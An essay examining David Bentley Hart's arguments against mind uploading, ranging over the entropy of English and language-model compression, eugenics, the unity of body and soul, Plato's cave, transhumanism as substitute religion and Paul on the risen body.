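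The claim about randomness is false. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a computer ordinarily uses eight bits to store a character of English. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would need 4.70 bits. Because some letters, such as E, are more common than others, such as Z, the figure falls to 4.03, according to Goshen College's *Entropy of the English language*.

Spelling, grammar and sense reduce it much further. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess a text one letter at a time and counted their guesses. He used the counts to estimate that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, as Teahan and Cleary (1996) report in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*.

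The same game works with a language model, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes how the model's guesses compress a text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Recording the one that actually comes next takes about one bit if its probability was one half, and ten bits if it was one in 1,024. A second computer recovers the text exactly by running the same model and using the stored bits to correct its guesses.

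Tacconelli (2026) used this method in *Nacrith* to compress *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to 0.918 bits per character, or 11.5% of its original size. Carman says that no machine could intend a clever mistake like Alice's "Curiouser and curiouser!", and he may be right, but an algorithm can reproduce it. There is no reason to expect a translation of *Anna Karenina* to compress very differently.

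Tacconelli's model takes up about 500 megabytes, some three thousand times as much as the book, and its training data may have included *Alice*, so a defender of Hart could object that the comparison is unfair. But gzip, a small compression program with no stored knowledge of English, reduces the book to roughly 36% of its size. It could not do that to random letters stored the same way. Shannon's estimate did not involve a language model either.

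Carman adds that the words become less predictable as a story continues. Scheibner and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found the opposite in many of the texts they studied. The more of a text the model was given, the better it predicted what came next, and it was still improving at around 10,000 characters, or several pages. One would expect this of a novel, since a reader who has met Anna and Vronsky will be less surprised by their names and by much of what they say to each other.

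Part of Hart's argument is sound. No short formula generates *Anna Karenina*, and even the compressed *Alice* takes up about 17 kilobytes, which record the choices the model could not predict. But unpredictability is not a sign of meaning, since a page of random letters is meaningless yet harder to compress than a page of Tolstoy.

Hart is also right that bits do not measure meaning. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same letters but describe different events, which is a good reason not to confuse Shannon's kind of information with understanding. But this is true no matter how well English compresses, and it brings us back to the question of how symbols get their meaning.

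Even if *Anna Karenina* were as random as Hermes says, a computer could store a perfect copy of it. Uploading would require technicians to copy a brain, but not to find a shorter description of it first.

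## Why Hart thinks the hope itself is degrading

Hart thinks the wish to live as software is contemptible as well as impossible. Its impossibility alone would not make it shameful, just as few people now despise alchemists for wanting to turn lead into gold. Hart's reasons for despising the wish go back to "The Anti-Theology of the Body", his 2005 essay on John Paul II and the engineering of human beings.

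### Who decides which lives are worth living

The American Conservative's *Theology of the Body, Theology of Human Nature*, whose author is Orthodox like Hart, praises Hart's essay for "making short work of transhumanist nonsense". Hart's more serious target is eugenics. A 2023 blog post, Liber Locorum Communium's *a perfect and unremitting enmity*, transcribes a passage in which he imagines choosing which human traits to eliminate. He jokes that he would start with any gene for "moral idiocy", to prevent more people like Joseph Fletcher, Peter Singer, Linus Pauling or James Rachels. He then takes the joke back. He thinks that only people who believe somebody should decide who lives will ever make such decisions, and that this belief already shows a vicious character.

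Hart had some reason to pick these names, though none of the four founded or led the transhumanist movement. Fletcher, an American ethicist, proposed in 1972 that a human being with an IQ below 20 was not a person. Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel prizes, suggested tattooing the foreheads of young people who carried the sickle-cell gene, so that two carriers would not fall in love. Singer has argued that parents may sometimes end the life of a severely disabled newborn. Rachels argued that killing a dying patient can be no worse than letting the patient die.

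Hart's argument is clever but proves less than he wants. It shows that people who make these decisions must approve of making them, but not that they are vicious, unless the approval is itself a vice, which Singer would deny. The argument also applies only to technologies that select who will live. Choosing among embryos does this, at least for someone who agrees with Hart, in the opening that First Things reprinted, that God calls each human being to eternity from "the very first moment of existence". Uploading would not select anyone, and neither does treating a living patient. For example, in the gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease that American regulators approved in December 2023, doctors alter a patient's own blood stem cells and put them back, and nobody has to decide whether the patient should have been born.

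Hart objects more broadly to any scheme that would make a human life "an instrumental moment within some larger design". This is a fair objection to a programme that would sacrifice living people for the sake of a better species, but not to a patient who volunteers for an operation on their own brain.

Hart did not expect to persuade his opponents. At the end of the essay, he writes that there can be "no debate" between the Christian vision of humanity and one that has left Christianity behind. Only conversion or apostasy can take a person from one to the other. He offers Christians "a perfect and unremitting enmity" towards the other side. Part of his reason is his claim that the belief in every person's absolute dignity came into the world with Christianity and may now be fading.

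But people can keep a belief after giving up the religion it came from. Harriet McBryde Johnson, a disability-rights lawyer and an atheist, went to Princeton in 2002 to argue with Singer, and she opposed him as firmly as Hart does. Other Christians have been more willing to talk. The Vatican's *Quo vadis, humanitas* (2026) describes its focus as "an engagement with the challenges of trans- and post-humanism". Hart later spent seventeen pages arguing with Chalmers, mostly from premises an unbeliever could accept.

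### Soul and body

Hart found in John Paul's homilies a view of the person to set against the engineers'. In Jenson's account, the pope begins with Adam in Genesis, who first becomes aware of himself as a person when he sees that his body is unlike the animals'. When he meets Eve, the difference between their bodies shows them that each can be a gift to the other. People therefore know themselves, and one another, through their bodies. Jenson concludes that we can dismiss any argument that begins "After all, it's only the body". The hope of uploading depends on a similar argument, since it treats the body as something a person could do without.

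Hart takes the unity of body and soul further in writing about Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman who died in March 2005 after a court allowed the removal of her feeding tube. She had spent fifteen years in what doctors diagnosed as a persistent vegetative state. Hart wrote that she was "to the last, a living soul", and that the people who touched her were touching her soul. The writer in The American Conservative finds this "bordering on the strange", arguing that two things have to differ before they can unite, and that fasting makes little sense unless the soul can discipline the flesh. The writer also argues that theologians who merge body and soul risk an error as bad as materialism.

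This is a difficulty for Hart's medical ethics, because on his view no brain injury could show that the soul had gone while the body still lived. It matters less for uploading, because Hart could be wrong that every living human body has a soul and still be right that no mind exists without a living body.

By 2022 Hart was using the word *psychē* for this bond between life and mind. His defense of the body may seem odd for a Platonist. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates compares the body to a prison and explains why a philosopher should be willing to leave it. Porphyry wrote that his teacher Plotinus, the founder of Neoplatonism, seemed ashamed of being in a body. Treder's complaint that nature imprisons the brain in the body has something in common with both.

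In The New Atlantis, Hart answers that modern readers confuse Plato with Descartes. He says the Platonists saw the body as "a reflection of an eternal form", suited by nature to life, and never as a machine with a ghost inside it. On his account, a living body is more like a smile, which can't exist apart from a face, than a glove, which keeps its shape when the hand comes out.

Hart is right that the Platonists did not think of bodies as machines. But some of them wanted to escape their bodies, and Hart's high regard for the body probably comes more from the Christian belief that God became flesh than from Platonism.

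### Plato's cave and the ruined earth

At the end of *Reality Minus*, Hart returns to Plato. In the *Republic*, prisoners who have spent their lives chained in a cave watch shadows on a wall and mistake them for reality. One gets free and climbs into the daylight. The sun, which stands for the Good, dazzles him, and when he goes back down he can no longer see well in the dark. Hart believes that every mind desires truth in this way, whatever the consequences. He thinks that settling in a simulation would be a retreat "deeper into the cave's shadows", and he finds "spiritual and moral cravenness" in Chalmers's suggestion that doing so may often be reasonable.

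The comparison doesn't quite work, because Plato's cave represents the ordinary visible world, where trees and rivers are shadows too. Hart agrees that if conscious people could live in a simulation, it would be as real as our world. They could do geometry there, love one another and wonder what goodness is, so it is hard to see why they would be further from the sun than we are. Plato also requires the freed prisoners to go back into the cave and help the others, so living among shadows is not always cowardly.

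Hart could reply that nature draws the mind upward because it is alive. He praises its "mysterious, wild, prodigal beauty", and says environmental catastrophe is a large part of the subtext of Chalmers's book. It depresses him that anyone could calmly consider escaping to "narcotic bliss or cowardly safety" as the living world dies. But the sentences he quotes from Chalmers, which compare the move to emigration, don't mention catastrophe.

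In *All Things Are Full of Gods*, Hart suggests why people might both ruin nature and think they can replace it. He writes, in a passage that Carman quotes in The New Atlantis, that modern people see the world as "a great reserve of material resources awaiting exploitation". Someone who sees a forest only as timber will find it easier to cut down, and may also be more satisfied with a picture of one.

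This is Hart's most persuasive complaint about the hope itself, and an atheist could make it. A society that expected to upload itself might do less to protect its rivers. That would also be a practical mistake, because its computers would still need electricity and repairs on the planet it had ruined.

But Hart also condemns people who would leave only after nature's "eclipse", when there was nothing left to save. This seems too harsh. A family that flees a flooded city is not cowardly, and in Genesis God tells Noah to build the ark, though Hart might reply that Noah took the animals with him. A parent might enter a simulation because their children could not survive outside it. Whether that was cowardly would depend on what they could still do for anyone who stayed behind.

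Hart ends by saying that minds so timid "would not be worth preserving in the first place". In a 2005 essay, he had written that only vicious people set themselves up to decide which lives are worth living. He would presumably answer that he is condemning a wish, not proposing to kill anyone, and that nobody will ever have to choose whether to preserve such minds. Even so, the remark is hard to reconcile with the 2005 essay, where he finds a hidden glory in every person, "even the least of us", which ought to include timid people.

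### Is transhumanism a substitute religion?

Some transhumanists expect technology to defeat death and transform the world. Christian eschatology, the teaching about the final destiny of persons and the world, makes similar promises. Critics therefore often call transhumanism a debased substitute for religion, and readers could easily assume that Hart does too.

Hart does not call the hope degrading in *Reality Minus*. He comes closest when he remarks that anyone who thinks the brain's physical details are irrelevant has entered "a kind of quasi-Platonic otherworld", in which only abstract patterns are real. This criticizes a theory of mind, not a hope for salvation. In a blog post that Commonweal quotes, he says that our longing for transcendence is "inextinguishable in us" and will always show itself in some form. A reader could infer that uploading is one such form, but Hart is mainly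 discussing beauty there.

Other writers make the claim directly. Tirosh-Samuelson puts it in her title, *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*. Delport (2023), in *The artifice of eternity*, argues that secular transhumanism "can be seen as a parody" of deification, and quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's answer to whether God exists, "Not yet". In 2005, the philosopher Patrick Hopkins compared transhumanists with religious believers and found that both want to rise above merely animal life but disagree about how to do it. This likeness alone does not show that transhumanism is a debased form of religion, just as irrigating a field is not a debased form of praying for rain, even though farmers do both to water their crops.

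At the end of his 2022 review, Hart describes people who have given up on heaven and want somewhere safe to live. His complaint is almost the opposite of the thesis that transhumanism is a substitute religion. A substitute religion would still seek heaven, but in the wrong way, as Kurzweil perhaps does.

The 2005 essay comes closer to the thesis, because it contrasts a technological future with deification, the Christian teaching that human beings are called to share in God's life. Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop, taught that God became human so that humans might become God. In an extract quoted in Walker's *Sown Psychic, Raised Spiritual* (2006), Hart says that every person already has this divine humanity, including those whom eugenicists called "defectives" and "morons", and that it does not belong to "some future, post-human race". If we could see it, he says, it would move us "either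 to worship or to terror".

Believers receive deification, a share in an infinite life, as a gift, and they don't have to be healthy, clever or rich to receive it. An uploaded mind might gain more memory and another thousand years, but it would still be finite, because adding more to something finite never makes it infinite.

If Hart is right about this, no technology could deify anyone, but that would not make it degrading to use technology to live longer. Christians take antibiotics, which do not deify anyone either. Some Christians go further, declaring in the Christian Transhumanist Association's *A Christian Transhumanist Confession* that science and technology "can participate in God's mission to renew the world", though they also warn that enhancing humans carries great risks. Cannon (2024), in *Beyond Disappointing Dreams of Sectarian Eschatology*, hopes that people will become divine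 through "both technological innovation and spiritual grace".

Hart could object that Cannon makes God and the engineers sound like partners who each do part of the job. In the older theology that Delport describes, God is not one more agent in the universe, so divine and human action do not compete. But then a Christian engineer who tries to slow ageing takes nothing away from God. Delport agrees that nobody can achieve deification without grace, but warns theologians against dividing nature sharply from artifice. When Dante invented the word *trasumanar*, "to pass beyond the human", for his ascent to heaven, he compared himself to Glaucus, who became a sea god after eating a magical herb.

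### The risen body

Hart despises the wish to leave the flesh behind, yet he thinks that Paul promised something similar. In his first letter to the Corinthians, Paul says that the body goes into the ground "psychical" and rises "spiritual", and that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God. In a 2018 essay, Hart argued that Paul meant the risen would have no flesh at all, though many Christians take the passage to mean that the same flesh will rise and never decay. He says that people in the ancient world understood spirit as a finer and stronger substance than flesh, and that the risen will have bodies like those of the angels.

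Mattson, in *How the Ancients Actually Heard Paul*, quotes Hart's complaint that Descartes stands between "us" and Paul's world, which was "at once concretely physical and vibrantly spiritual". Mattson replies that by "us" Hart means everyone except himself. Some ancient Christians would have disagreed with Hart too. In the second century, Irenaeus complained that heretics kept quoting Paul's line about flesh and blood, and insisted that the flesh would rise. A generation later, Tertullian wrote a book on the resurrection of the flesh, and Walker quotes his line that the flesh is the hinge of salvation. Both men lived much closer to Paul's world than we do, though they may have misunderstood him.

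If Hart has understood Paul and Paul was right, Hart cannot object to uploading just because it would replace flesh with something else. Nor can he say that a person is only a living organism, since the person will survive the change from an organic body to a spiritual one. In 2005 Jenson asked what the organic body that dies and the spiritual body that rises have in common, and regretted that John Paul had not discussed this difficulty. A transhumanist could ask Hart the same question and suggest, for example, memory or an unbroken stream of consciousness.

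Paul's word for the body that dies, "psychical", poses another difficulty for Hart because it comes from *psychē*, which he accuses uploaders of abandoning. In Genesis, God gives Adam and Eve garments of skin after they sin. Metanexus' *Technology and Eschatology* describes an Orthodox reading in which the garments stand for mortality and for "nearly everything that makes up human life as we know it". If our present biology is something like a set of clothes, wanting to take it off does not seem obviously degrading.

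Hart can still reply that resurrection is nothing like uploading. In the 2005 essay he calls the mortal body "the seed" of the immortal one. A seed grows into a tree, but an engineer who scanned the seed and built a model of a tree would have made something dead. An upload would likewise run on a computer, which is not alive, whereas the risen body would be more alive than flesh.

This position is consistent, but it means that leaving the flesh is not degrading in itself. Uploading would be degrading because people would give up life for something less, and that depends on Hart's earlier claim that a computer could have neither life nor mind. If uploaded people could think and feel, as Chalmers expects, Hart would need another reason to say they had lost anything by giving up their flesh.
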